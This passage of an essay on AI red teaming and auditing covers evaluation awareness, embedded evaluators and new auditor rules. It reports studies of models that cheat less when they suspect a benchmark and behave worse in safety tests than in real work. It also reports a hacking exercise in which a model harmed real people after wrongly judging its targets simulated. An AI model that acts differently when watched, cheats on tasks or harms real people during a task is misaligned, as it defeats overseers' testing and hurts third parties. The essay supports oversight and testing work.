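This method also assumes that the two teams find weaknesses independently. If they had similar training, they might have 14 finds in common instead of 10. The estimated total would then be about 21, the same as the number already found, and the company would think it had almost finished. The estimate is more useful when the teams have different backgrounds. Even then it is probably too low, since everyone tends to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones. It also covers only the version that the teams tested, so someone has to attack the model again after a repair.

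### Models that suspect a test

Testers may also get a misleading result because the model suspects that they are testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects this, a clean test result is weak evidence of how it will treat patients.

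A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and studies differ on what models do next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

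Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and a false description changed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. Testers should therefore consider what a model might infer about the purpose of a test, as well as whether it can detect that it is being tested.

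Developers don't always publish enough to show how much test awareness affects a model's behavior. Anthropic reported that it had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A tester could get a rough answer by running the same task with and without a hint, as peralice did.

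A model sometimes mistakes real people for part of a test. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs its actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI then repeated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

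Domain experts may also help make tests look like ordinary work, so that a model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. Someone who has run a hospital pharmacy knows what customers ask, which details they leave out and how they spell the names of drugs. A model might more easily recognize a test if an attack specialist invented the patient. UK AISI has built software that simulates realistic settings for tests, but no one seems to have checked whether experts' help makes such tests more convincing.

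### Who employs the testers

Testers have a reason to please a company that selects them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. In a 2023 survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents from leading AI laboratories agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. But an outside team can still depend on the company for fees and access.

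Outsiders can help even before they start work. While preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first scan had missed. Outsiders can also give the public an explanation that the developer's own investigation doesn't. Anthropic and UK AISI each published an assessment of the incident in Mythos 5's hacking exercise on October 23, 2026. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they had noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

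Outsiders usually know less about a model than the people who built it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, for example that its monitors would detect a rogue AI agent. The first pilot is with OpenAI. This gives evaluators much of the access that outsiders lack, but after months with a company's staff they may come to share the staff's assumptions and miss the same weaknesses, even if someone else pays them.

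### What the rules ask of auditors

Two new sets of commitments will soon create demand for people who do this work. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The only words about auditors in the White House's list of deadlines are "Hire an external auditor", so the companies can decide what skills the auditors need.

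From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California and New York have no such requirement. A first violation of the Illinois act can cost up to $1 million, and later violations up to $3 million.

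It is less clear whether Illinois specifies what auditors must be able to do. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, mentions audit rules on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication, but no qualifications for auditors. The act itself may say more. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the act describes a profession that does not exist.

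Even a strict rule on qualifications might not produce good testers, because the audits check compliance. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if none of them would have found a flaw like KataGo's. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red teaming is not an audit, and that people who treat it as one may share less about vulnerabilities.

Compliance audits could still find organizational failures that red teaming tends to miss. Singh and colleagues argue that testers concentrate too much on prompting finished models and should also examine the organizations that build them. An auditor with access to a company's records could check for things that a conversation with the model wouldn't reveal, such as whether the company released it before repairing a serious weakness or ignored its own limit on acceptable risk.

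Feffer and colleagues worry that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Audits could also become theater if companies can satisfy the rules by hiring any firm with a respectable name. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. Regulators could use that time to test prospective auditors on company records, some with planted violations and some from a company that followed the rules, and publish how many violations each firm missed and how many it reported by mistake.
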